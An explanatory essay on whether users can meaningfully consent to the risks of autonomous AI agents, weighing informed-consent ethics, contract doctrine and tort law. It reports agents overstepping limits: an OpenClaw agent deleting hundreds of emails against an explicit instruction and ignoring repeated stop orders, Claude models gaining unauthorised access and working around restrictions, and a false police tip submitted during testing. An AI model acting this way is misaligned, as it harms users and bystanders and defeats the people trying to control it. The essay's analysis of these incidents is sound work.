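# Whether users can meaningfully consent to the risks of autonomous AI agents

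## What it means to consent to an AI agent's risks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a goal in several steps by acting on files, accounts, websites or other tools. Whereas a chatbot can draft an email for the user to send, an agent can send it and may also be able to delete the user's other emails. People who use agents agree to this in some form by accepting terms, choosing settings and approving tasks. Informed consent, a more demanding standard from medicine and medical research, is voluntary authorisation by a competent person who has received and understood the information that matters to the decision. People disagree about whether the ordinary ways of agreeing to an agent meet that standard, and whether they need to, given that even an agent's developers cannot foresee all the ways it may fail. This dispute is about risks to the users themselves, such as lost files, drained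 accounts and exposed correspondence. Agents also affect bystanders. A user's consent does not cover those effects, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats whose consent governs them as an open question.

### The inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, was an open-source program she ran on a home computer and instructed through WhatsApp. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

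The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model behind the agent can hold only so much text at once. Yue concluded that the compression had dropped her instruction. Landymore recounts the exchange from her screenshots in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. The agent wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. She ordered it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. By then, according to a later message from the agent, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

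The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she could not say whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it, which fits badly with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. A language model's account of its own past conduct is weak evidence, and her question had just mentioned the instruction. Still, even an expert with the screenshots and full access to the machine could not be sure why it happened. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that the software practitioners it interviewed and surveyed cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what the agent had done.

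### What an autonomy setting changes

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish this from what the agent is able to do. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and little power, while one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has low autonomy and more power. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and tools the same at every level.

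| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code as the user works | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | The plan, and any task the user wants to take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences | Feedback, pauses and requests for changes |
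| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approvals, for kinds of action the user can list beforehand |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report alone | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Developers decide which levels of autonomy a product offers, and an autonomy setting lets the user choose among them how much the agent may do without asking. Auth0, an identity-management company, warns OpenClaw users to learn the difference between "Elevated: Ask" and "Elevated: Full", because "Full" gives the program silent root access, meaning unrestricted control of the computer. Although the model is equally capable under both settings, the choice determines who decides about each action, and therefore how much the user's earlier agreement has to cover.

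Yue wanted a role close to the approver's, and she asked for it by typing a sentence into the conversation. The program could already delete mail, so the limit depended on the model retaining that sentence. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan. Compaction would not have removed a block on deletion that was enforced outside the conversation.

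### Four moments of saying yes

Users first agree to terms and warnings at sign-up or installation, often through clickwrap, in which a person accepts contract terms by ticking a box or pressing a button. A copy of OpenClaw's setup code includes a warning that the software is a hobby project in beta, that it can read files and run actions, and that a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things. The warning advises anyone uncomfortable with basic security not to run the program. The user must then confirm the line "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?", with "no" as the preset answer. The changelog of Clawdbot (2026), as the project was then called, lists a security checkpoint of this kind in version 2026.1.15, more than a month before Yue's posts, but it is unknown whether she saw it.

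Users also consent when they choose an autonomy setting or write a standing rule, which tells the agent in advance that a kind of action is allowed, needs approval or is forbidden. They consent again when they assign a task, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that instructions are always incomplete, whether the agent is an AI or a human. A user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform has not specified which customers to target or how to market to them, so the agent has to interpret its own authority. It could ask, but questions take up the user's time and reduce the benefit of delegating.

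The last moment is the permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action while the agent works. It is the most specific of the four, but it becomes less effective with repeated use. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping by disengaged users among the unsolved problems of the approver level, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* predicts that asking for explicit consent to every decision would fail as cookie banners did, through habituation, the loss of attention that comes from seeing a prompt often. If users instead approve one high-level request, it can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, and without a defined scope their approval can end up covering dealings with parties they never meant to authorise. In general, users who consent earlier agree to more while knowing less about what will happen.

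### The conditions of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list the elements on which the literature largely agrees: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, here making the decision, and it comes in degrees; a patient may be competent to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one. Voluntariness requires that other people do not substantially control the choice. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, limit disclosure to material information, which includes the risks that a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. They also require less than complete understanding, which nobody could achieve, but more than a signature, because consent would lose its moral significance if signing were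 enough.

Disclosure is not always necessary or sufficient for understanding. A physician about to undergo a familiar operation may need no disclosure, because she already knows the risks. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who receives a fair explanation but does not understand it has validly consented, and much of the disagreement about AI agents is over the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one camp holding that such a person has not given autonomous authorisation, and another holding that a real opportunity to understand is enough. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person giving it has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose.

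Faden and Beauchamp stress the element of authorisation. A patient who goes along with a doctor's orders has assented, but he authorises the treatment only if he uses his own authority to permit it. A person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for what follows and transfers to someone else the right to carry it out. The permission can be broad, leaving the other party to act within general guidelines, or narrow, covering one carefully described procedure.

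From this Faden and Beauchamp derive two senses of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, meaning that a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of others' control, intentionally authorises something. In the second, it is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Their example of the first without the second is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought and full discussion, to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is ineffective under the rules. For the reverse, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. Institutions rely on rules of the second kind because they are easier to monitor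 and enforce. Faden and Beauchamp accept that such rules must also weigh cost and fairness, but they judge them morally against the first sense. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that are not autonomous.

Clicks on a setup screen are consent in the second sense. OpenClaw's installer shows how far the two senses can differ, since an installation command with the option "accept-risk" passes the check without displaying the warning. Somebody chose to type the option, but the software cannot detect whether that person knew what the risk was.

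Faden and Beauchamp would object to some uses of informed consent for AI agents. They consider whether hiring an agent or authorising a repair might count as informed consent, and reply that the concept could be stretched that far but the term has historically belonged to medicine and research. The structure of authorisation does seem to apply to AI agents, because a person who connects one to her mailbox uses her own right over the mailbox to let the agent act in it. A doctor's duties to a patient apply less easily, and anyone who wants software companies to bear similar duties has to argue for them separately. OpenClaw's documentation may help that argument, since it describes the program as "both a product and an experiment".

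### Delegation, waiver and trust

A user who consents to an agent's risks accepts that something may go wrong while it works. This is easy to confuse with delegation, which settles what the agent may do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes using an agent as delegating the user's own powers, and borrows from agency law the principle that a delegate who exceeds its authorisation commits a wrong. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that the authorisation should be explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, so that permission for one job does not become a general licence to act inside an account. A user can accept that an agent may malfunction without authorising the malfunction, just as a patient who accepts a small risk of nerve damage has not authorised the surgeon to cut the nerve.

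Accepting a risk also does not mean giving up the right to complain or be compensated if harm follows. Faden and Beauchamp allow that the person who authorised an act may be entirely responsible for its consequences, but only if whoever carried it out was not negligent. This is harder to apply to software because a program, unlike a surgeon, cannot be held responsible, so responsibility falls on the user, on some company or on nobody. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford used Yue's case to make this point at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. She calls companies' habit of blaming the algorithm "accountability laundering".

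Trust is also different from consent, because it is an expectation about how someone or something will behave and doesn't grant permission. It can be a sensible substitute for knowledge, and people often place this kind of trust in doctors and banks. Yue wrote that OpenClaw had gained her trust by handling unimportant mail well, but that test left out the condition under which the agent failed.

### How the inbox case measures up

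Yue was as competent to make this decision as almost anyone, and nothing suggests that anyone pressured her. It is doubtful that she was told enough about the risks, because the setup warning covered file access and unsafe actions in general terms and didn't mention compaction or the chance that an instruction could drop out of a long session. She knew that agents can misbehave, but she was wrong on the point that mattered, and by her own account she became overconfident because the test inbox had gone smoothly.

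Authorisation is the clearest issue in Yue's case. She authorised the agent to read and to suggest, and expressly withheld permission to delete. The deletion was therefore overreach, meaning an action the user did not authorise, whether or not it does harm. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses a wider category, in which a delegation fails whenever the agent departs from what its user expected. Yue's case falls under both. Researchers have since begun to measure how often agents overreach. Yue also tried to withdraw the task from her phone and could not. *Delegation Rights* treats a delegation as valid only if the user can effectively revoke it.

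Yue ran experimental software on an account she cared about, and she called the result a "rookie mistake". She arguably accepted a general risk of malfunction, and the deletion was one instance of it. But she could accept that risk without permitting the deletion. A better warning might have improved her understanding, but she still would not have authorised the deletion.

### Where the four views part

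Some argue that an adult who switches on an agent after fair warning has accepted its risks, as the buyer of any powerful tool does. Opponents reply that users cannot authorise an agent with a click if they have no means of understanding its behaviour. Others think consent to unknown risks can be valid under safeguards, as with broad consent in research. Since 2018, for example, US rules have let people who give blood in a trial allow its use in future trials that have not been specified. A fourth view is that some protections should not depend on consent at all, much as a participant arguably cannot sign away the right to leave a clinical trial.

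These views differ partly on facts, such as whether people read and understand terms, warnings and error rates, and whether permission prompts inform users or train them to click. They also differ on which risks are material, how far consent at the start of a task covers steps that nobody listed, who has made the choice when an autonomy setting is on by default, and whether courts should hold users to the terms, all of which are questions of judgement. People can also agree on a fact but give it different weight. Someone who thinks that enabling an agent is enough for consent can accept that hardly anyone reads the terms, provided users had a fair chance to, while someone who thinks that a click cannot authorise an opaque agent would find the same fact nearly decisive.

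## The case that switching an agent on is consent enough

People who hold this view argue that adults ordinarily accept risks they understand only roughly. A patient agrees to an operation without being able to list everything that could go wrong. A skier does not know which patch of ice will make her fall, and an employer who gives a new bookkeeper the company's bank login cannot be sure what he will do with it. Each still judges the risk worth taking. If not knowing the details invalidated their consent, people could consent to very little, and overriding their choices would treat competent adults as incompetent. So a user who has had a fair chance to read that an agent is "inherently risky", and then answers "yes", has made a decision that others should respect.

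The obvious objection is that this user is competent but uninformed. Defenders can answer that she knows she is uninformed and can weigh her ignorance like any other drawback. She might then connect the agent to a spare email account, or not use it at all. The dispute is largely over whether it is enough to know that something may go wrong, without understanding how the agent fails. Defenders' arguments come mostly from work in law and economics about other products, and they differ in how much they require the user to know.

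### Agreeing without reading

Under the objective theory of assent, a person agrees to a contract through words or acts that a reasonable observer would take as agreement, whatever she privately thinks. Feldman (2014), in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, defends the theory against Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor who calls mass-market forms "purported contracts". He collects decisions in which courts hold signers to a contract whether or not they read or understood it, unless the other side committed fraud or something similar. The courts reason partly that the other party plans around the signature, and partly that written contracts would be worth little if people could escape them by saying they had not read them.

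Under this argument, the user doesn't need to know anything about the risk and only has to do something that looks like agreeing, although with clickwrap courts also consider whether the screen gave reasonable notice of the terms. The theory therefore explains well why a contract exists, but it does little to show whether the user accepted a particular danger. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, it establishes that she consented under an institution's rules, but leaves open whether she gave autonomous authorisation. The point about reliance is also weaker when a company knows that hardly anyone reads its terms, because it cannot take a click as evidence that the user accepted any one of them.

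Feldman answers that courts can already refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms under the doctrine of unconscionability. He adds that nearly all American contracts consist largely of standard forms, so requiring actual, subjective agreement would disrupt the whole system. He acknowledges that decisions conflict on whether customers really assent to take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the American commercial code, conceded in a 1960 passage quoted in *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (1995) that customers do not assent to the individual clauses of a printed form. They agree specifically to the few terms they bargained over and to the broad type of transaction, and give "blanket assent" to any other terms that are not unreasonable and do not undercut the bargain. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman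 and Rachlinski, 2002) finds that American courts broadly follow him, enforcing standard terms except where they think a business has gone too far, and recommends the same approach for online contracts.

To give blanket assent, the user needs to know what kind of deal she is making and its main terms, but not the small print. Her protection then depends on what a judge counts as "unreasonable", a standard she did not choose. In car hire or insurance, a judge can compare a clause with decades of practice, but there is no settled practice yet on who bears the loss when an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email.

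Scholars have also doubted the theory of blanket assent itself. Meiklejohn's *Castles in the Air* (1994), which is about sales between organisations, found it intuitively appealing but without empirical support. Warkentine's *Beyond Unconscionability* instead proposes "knowing assent" as the test for terms that nobody bargained over. Defenders can reply that people often leave details to others, and that this is sensible as long as someone checks for abuse.

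Blanket assent covers the company's terms, but extending it to whatever the agent does requires a further argument. Llewellyn's reasoning may even count against extending it. In Summer Yue's case, the closest thing to a bargained term was her instruction not to act until told. If his theory applies to instructions as well as contracts, a general warning on a setup screen could not cancel her specific instruction.

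### Careful readers who protect the rest

Users might not need to read the terms if enough other people do. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argue that companies selling to a mass market usually cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, so they offer everyone the same deal. If enough customers compare offers, companies have to compete for them, which benefits the careless ones too.

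Schwartz and Wilde give the example of a market for clothes dryers. Each dryer has variable costs of $200 and sells for $400 under competition, though customers would pay up to $500. A shop that sells 100 dryers at $400 makes $20,000 above its variable costs, which just covers its fixed costs. If it charges $500, it loses the customers who compare shops but makes $300 on each of the others. When 40 of the 100 compare, it makes only $18,000, so raising the price does not pay. When only 20 compare, it makes $24,000, and the customers who didn't compare overpay. The shop breaks even on the increase when one-third of customers compare, and Schwartz and Wilde cite surveys in which 35% or more of people buying large appliances visited at least two shops.

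A contract term that adds *g* to a profit of *m* per customer is profitable only if fewer than *g*/(*m* + *g*) of the customers leave over it. Suppose a company makes $10 a month from each subscriber to its agent and could save $1 of that subscriber's monthly cost by disclaiming responsibility for lost files. The disclaimer is profitable only if fewer than one subscriber in eleven, about 9%, would leave. If it saved $10, half of the subscribers would have to leave to make it unprofitable, and they would have to notice it first. A small group of careful readers can therefore deter minor clauses more easily than the ones that shift the largest losses to users.

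Schwartz and Wilde acknowledge that their argument has limits. Terms are harder to compare than prices, so companies can compete on price and still keep a harsh clause in the small print. Careless customers also lose the benefit if a company can identify the careful ones and treat them differently. A company that sells agents can do this by negotiating separate contracts with large businesses, whose lawyers read the terms, while individual users accept the standard form. The argument also requires careful and careless customers to want similar things, which is doubtful if the people who study an agent's terms are enthusiasts who want it to have more freedom.

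Hillman and Rachlinski are more pessimistic. They think customers' failure to read undermines market pressure and tempts businesses to offer an attractive price and recover the cost through one-sided terms. Schwartz and Wilde point to car warranties, which were written in obscure language and fine print in the late 1950s, yet manufacturers began competing on warranty coverage in the 1960s. They also warn that banning harsh terms stops customers from knowingly accepting them for a lower price.

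This argument allows the individual user to know nothing, but it requires other customers to know a good deal. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the terms are probably decent, not that she consented to them. It also works only for things customers can compare, such as published clauses. They cannot reward the company whose agent is least likely to lose an instruction if nobody has measured that. Schwartz and Wilde mostly set aside cases where buyers do not know what their options are, such as a drug with side effects they have never heard of, because economic theory had not resolved them.

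### Assuming a risk

Assumption of risk is a defence in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The defendant must show that the injured person knew the facts that made a situation dangerous, knew that it was dangerous, understood the nature and extent of the danger, and voluntarily faced it. *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022, Boston University Law Review) describes three forms of the defence and applies it to AI. The examples in the last column below are illustrations, not decided cases.

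| Form | When it arises | Usual effect | What it might look like with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | The person agrees, usually in writing, to accept a risk | Bars the claim if a court enforces the agreement | The user signs a waiver for losses the agent causes |
| Implied, primary | The risk is inherent in the activity and is common knowledge or obvious | The defendant owed no duty, so the claim fails | The agent misreads an ambiguous request |
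| Implied, secondary | The person carries on despite knowing of a risk that the defendant's negligence created | Bars or reduces compensation, depending on the state | The user keeps running an agent with a fault she has read about |

Stein reports that at least 46 American states allowed express waivers in January 2022. Courts may still refuse to enforce one if the person had no real choice about signing, and waivers often do not cover gross negligence.

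Courts in most states look at what the particular person understood. They have rejected the assumption-of-risk defence against a novice skier who had never ridden a ski lift and against a first-time rider of a mechanical bull. They have accepted it against an electrician with more than a decade's experience and against a man who had ridden dirt bikes for over 12 years. It is less clear how specific the knowledge must be. One court held that an experienced mechanic who knew the general risks of welding had not assumed the risk of a flame caused by drilling, while another held that a pilot's training and experience with light aircraft were enough for a new kind of ultralight.

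Stein argues that AI users usually meet the voluntary requirement easily, because early adopters are eager to try new products. Their knowledge of the risk is harder to establish. She cites a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Researchers often discover such flaws only when they appear in practice, so users can hardly appreciate them beforehand. If courts required full understanding, companies would almost never have the defence, but if they treated eager use as knowledge, most injured users would recover nothing.

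Stein borrows from informed consent because in medicine, as in many cases about risky products, one side knows much more than the person who bears the risk. She would have courts give more weight to what the company disclosed. Courts would judge users with specialist knowledge by what they actually knew, and other users by what a reasonable person would have understood. She recognises that the parallel is incomplete, because a doctor must act in the patient's interests and disclose reasonable alternatives, and a seller has neither duty.

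Her best support for the view that enabling an agent is consent enough comes from cases on experimental treatment. Courts have accepted the defence against patients who turned down conventional cancer surgery for an unconventional therapy. Using experimental software such as OpenClaw looks similar, but these patients knew what the standard treatment was and had refused it. Courts have also held that people who accept the ordinary complications of an experimental device have not accepted defects in its design. Companies that sell agents would presumably call prompt injection an inherent risk, while injured users would call it a defect.

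Under Stein's proposal, a court would judge Yue by her own knowledge because she is a specialist. It could find her general expertise insufficient if it followed the welding case, or sufficient if it followed the ultralight case. The doctrine may not apply to lost email at all, since software, as Stein notes, often does not cause the kinds of injury that tort law usually remedies. As a model of what it takes to accept a risk, the doctrine is also a poor fit for the view it seems to support, that switching an agent on is consent enough, because it requires more knowledge than a click can show.

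### Hiring a person

An employer cannot foresee everything a new human assistant will do either, and her instructions will be as incomplete as those she would give an AI agent. Nobody concludes from this that she has not consented to having an assistant. She deals with the uncertainty by checking references and starting the assistant on minor work, much as Yue started her agent on a test inbox.

The employer needs some knowledge, but she has most of it from a lifetime among people. She knows that assistants get tired, cut corners and occasionally steal, and can plan for this. These expectations are a poor guide to how an agent fails. A human assistant who had followed an instruction for weeks would be unlikely to forget it because the next inbox was bigger, and he would probably stop if his employer shouted at him to. He also has a job and a reputation to lose. Defenders can respond that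 people have learned to use many machines that fail in unfamiliar ways, and that the company behind an agent has a reputation to lose even if the agent does not.

Anyone who gives that response concedes that somebody should be answerable. An employer who accepts some chance of theft still has a claim against a bookkeeper who steals. On this reading, the comparison supports the user's right to put an agent to work, but it gives no reason to think she has also agreed to bear every loss.

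### Learning by use

Users who know too little on the first day may know enough after a month. Schwartz and Wilde make a similar point about goods that people can judge only by using them. A person who regularly buys milk soon learns which brand she likes, and then chooses as if she could inspect it in the shop. Stein expects knowledge of AI's risks to spread through experience, other users' accounts and trusted bodies that certify products, even among people who never learn how the technology works. On this argument, a user's decision to keep using the agent counts for more than her first "yes", which may mean little.

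Users soon learn from experience about frequent, small failures, such as stiff emails or inconvenient flight bookings, but they can easily miss rare ones. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong on each task, independent of earlier tasks, about 90% of users will complete their first 100 tasks without seeing it happen. They will have grown more confident in the agent although the risk has not changed. Some failures, like the one Yue met, may never appear in small trials. An update to the underlying model can also make earlier experience a poor guide.

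Defenders can point out that users also learn from others. Yue's posts warned many people about a failure they had never encountered, and a certifier could test thousands of tasks that no individual would run. This strengthens the argument but makes it depend on companies and users reporting failures and on other users hearing about them. Usage data can show whether experienced users give their agents more freedom, but a user may do so because she has learned what the agent gets wrong or because nothing has gone wrong yet. Learning by use supports consent best when users often repeat a task and can undo it.

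## The case that a click cannot authorise an opaque agent

A user may learn from experience what her agent has done, but she has to consent to what it will do next. Critics of consent by clicking say that nobody can tell her that. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person can authorise only what she understands when she agrees.
2. Nobody can describe in advance everything an agent will do, including the company that built it.
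3. So the user does not understand what she would be authorising.
4. So her click authorises nothing in particular.

The conclusion follows only if understanding an action requires a specific description of it. Faden and Beauchamp, however, allow for broad permissions. A user who asks an agent to tidy her calendar has authorised it to move appointments, even if she could not have listed which ones. If her click had authorised nothing, the agent would not have had permission even to open the calendar. Critics therefore have to show that a broad permission is too general to cover what agents do when they go wrong.

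They also rely on the claim about prediction, for which *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the technical grounds. An agent's behaviour comes from a neural network with many interconnected layers, and researchers have managed to reverse-engineer mainly small networks. In large models, a single neuron often encodes several unrelated concepts. New abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow, and agents can find shortcuts that nobody intended.

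Still, people can often predict behaviour they cannot explain. A developer who has no idea why a model picked one flight over another may know from testing that it almost always books the right date. The claim that opacity prevents prediction is most plausible for rare actions in unfamiliar conditions, such as an inbox much larger than the one Summer Yue had used for her trial.

### What is wrong with a click

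Most critics of digital consent were writing about privacy policies and data collection, and they disagree about what is wrong with consent. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) describe growing doubts across American law about both the "empirical feasibility" of consent (whether people can give proper consent in practice) and its "moral efficacy" (whether their consent would justify much if they did).

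In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure, the legal requirement that one party give another information to help them choose well, fails in fields from mortgages to medicine. People do not want to make most of the decisions it is meant to inform, skip the information they receive, and could not master it if they tried. This argument would apply even if agents were not opaque, because few users would understand a full list of what an agent might do. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are criticising lawmakers' reliance on disclosure. Someone who thinks that switching an agent on is consent enough could agree with them and still say that adults should be free to choose with whatever knowledge they have.

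In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) come closer to the argument from opacity, because they measure digital consent against a standard of knowing and voluntary agreement. They name three defects: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. A user who does not understand how an agent can fail gives unwitting consent. An employee whose manager insists she use one might be giving coerced consent, and a child who sets one up on a parent's account might lack the capacity to consent at all. A better understanding of the agent would help only the first of these users.

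Asking users more often does not solve the problem either. In *The Consent Burden*, Corren argues that regulators should count the burden consent places on individuals, as they already count regulation's burden on companies. Corren sees a high consent burden as a sign that companies have too much power and regulators have done too little. By that measure, an agent that asked permission for every action could leave its user worse off, even though it would produce a fuller record of her consent.

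Elettra Bietti's objection is moral. In *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019), she denies that consent can change rights and duties in the way it is supposed to. She also argues that it harms consumers by burdening them with decisions they cannot meaningfully make, by subordinating their dignity to platforms' economic interests, and by making people resist alternatives. Only the point about meaningless decisions depends on users' ignorance. Because her objection would still apply if users were perfectly informed, it does not rest on opacity, and it leads more naturally to protections that users cannot sign away.

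Daniel Solove accepts most of this argument but would keep a smaller role for consent. In *Murky Consent* (2024) he argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction, partly because even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. He wants the law to treat it as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none, so that it gives a company only a weak and limited licence. The company would also have duties, including to act loyally and to avoid unreasonable risk. Applied to agents, this would mean that a user's click lets the agent into her mailbox, but the company cannot use the click to excuse a deletion she had no reason to expect.

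Many scholars share these critics' doubts about consent. Frischmann (2019), in *Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent*, calls consent by clicking "a sham", and Lemley (2025), in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, reports that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves". But their agreement about privacy does not settle whether a click can authorise an AI agent.

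*I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, extends the critique to generative AI. European data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed. The article questions how consent can be specific when the possible uses of AI-generated content are almost limitless, or informed when developers sometimes cannot explain a model's output. In one example, an actor agrees to record an audiobook, and a synthetic version of their voice might later be used to endorse a politician. Whoever decides to use the voice that way could in principle ask the actor first, but when an agent deletes a mailbox, there may be nobody who planned the deletion and could have asked the user.

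### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes the company knows about a risk and the user does not. For example, it may have seen its agent lose instructions in long sessions and left this out of the setup warning. The company can fix this by telling users. If it doesn't, it has a weak claim to their consent, even on the view that enabling the agent is enough to count as consent, because that view assumes a fair warning.

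In other cases people know that a failure can happen, but not how often. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, shows that counting failures is hard even for a company with detailed records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no other cases as severe. The four incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so they do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

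A user can still reason about a failure whose rate is unknown. She knows how bad losing her mailbox would be, and can decide whether she would accept that loss at any plausible rate. Researchers can also narrow the uncertainty by testing. Neither is possible for a failure that nobody has thought of, because the company cannot warn her about it and researchers do not know to test for it. The argument from opacity is strongest for these failures, since the company cannot repair the user's consent by being more honest or diligent about the failures it knows.

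### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a possible example of an unimagined failure. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

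Anthropic was in the position of a user here, though it knew far more about the model than any customer does. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Somebody might well have predicted that an agent told to try things on random websites would eventually send a form it shouldn't, but a false murder tip is much harder to predict.

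Nobody knew about the tip until Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators, so it did little damage.

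Any harm it caused would have fallen on the police and a victim's family, and no user can accept risks on their behalf. The delay matters for users' consent because people can learn from a failure only after somebody notices it.

The other incidents in the report include Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server and reaching data restricted by a token or a fee. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Knowing this pattern makes similar failures less surprising, so a company can warn users about persistence even if it cannot predict which restriction an agent will try to get around.

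Failures that nobody had imagined can be measured quite soon after they appear. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the security company Aikido built a mock version of a gym's booking system after reports that an Australian developer's OpenClaw assistant had hacked the real one. The agent exploited the mock system's flaw in nine of ten tests. An agent's opacity therefore depends partly on how long people have observed it, although new models and uses keep adding failures that nobody has seen.

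### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

American negligence law raises a similar question, because a company is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's devices and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The resident would argue that anyone could foresee an injury from a malfunctioning agent, while the developer would say that nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of events.

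Several of the scholars whose work Abungu reviews favour describing the harm in general terms. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure how courts will decide, and two judges could plausibly reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

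Abungu argues that opacity results from developers' "abstraction choices". Developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability, so they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability. Under Abungu's proposal, courts would accept from the start that agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and that developers owe a duty of care. They would then decide from the details of each case whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was closely enough connected to that carelessness. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help a user who lost her email.

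How much choice developers have is debatable. Abungu acknowledges that researchers cannot yet interpret large networks well, so a developer cannot pick an equally capable but transparent agent. But the developer can choose whether to sell an opaque one, and that may be enough to justify liability.

If a description as general as "an agent may malfunction and injure someone" is specific enough to make a developer liable, companies can say that it is also specific enough for a user to accept. But a company that says nobody could have foreseen a failure will struggle to show that the user knowingly accepted it. Critics of consent can also reply that a developer only has to foresee a type of harm to take precautions against it, whereas a user who accepts that type of harm has still not authorised the act that causes it, as Yue's case showed.

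### Surgery and marriage

If people could authorise only what someone can describe in advance, much widely accepted consent would also be invalid. A surgeon cannot predict every complication, and a couple who marry know little about their next forty years. Anyone who argues that a click on an agent's setup screen is not valid consent has to explain why consent to surgery or marriage is.

A reply can draw on Richards and Hartzog, who consider digital consent most valid when people choose infrequently, can vividly imagine the possible harms and have reason to take the choice seriously. Surgery and marriage usually meet all three conditions. Surgeons have also performed most operations many times and counted the complications, and most couples have known each other for a while and seen other marriages fail.

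Agents meet these conditions less well but do not fail all of them. Users answer permission prompts often, but they rarely install an agent, and Yue's posts made at least one kind of harm easy to picture. The reply is therefore a good argument against treating a long run of approvals as consent, or a click as consent to a failure nobody had imagined. It is a much weaker argument against treating a considered decision to connect an agent to a mailbox as consent.

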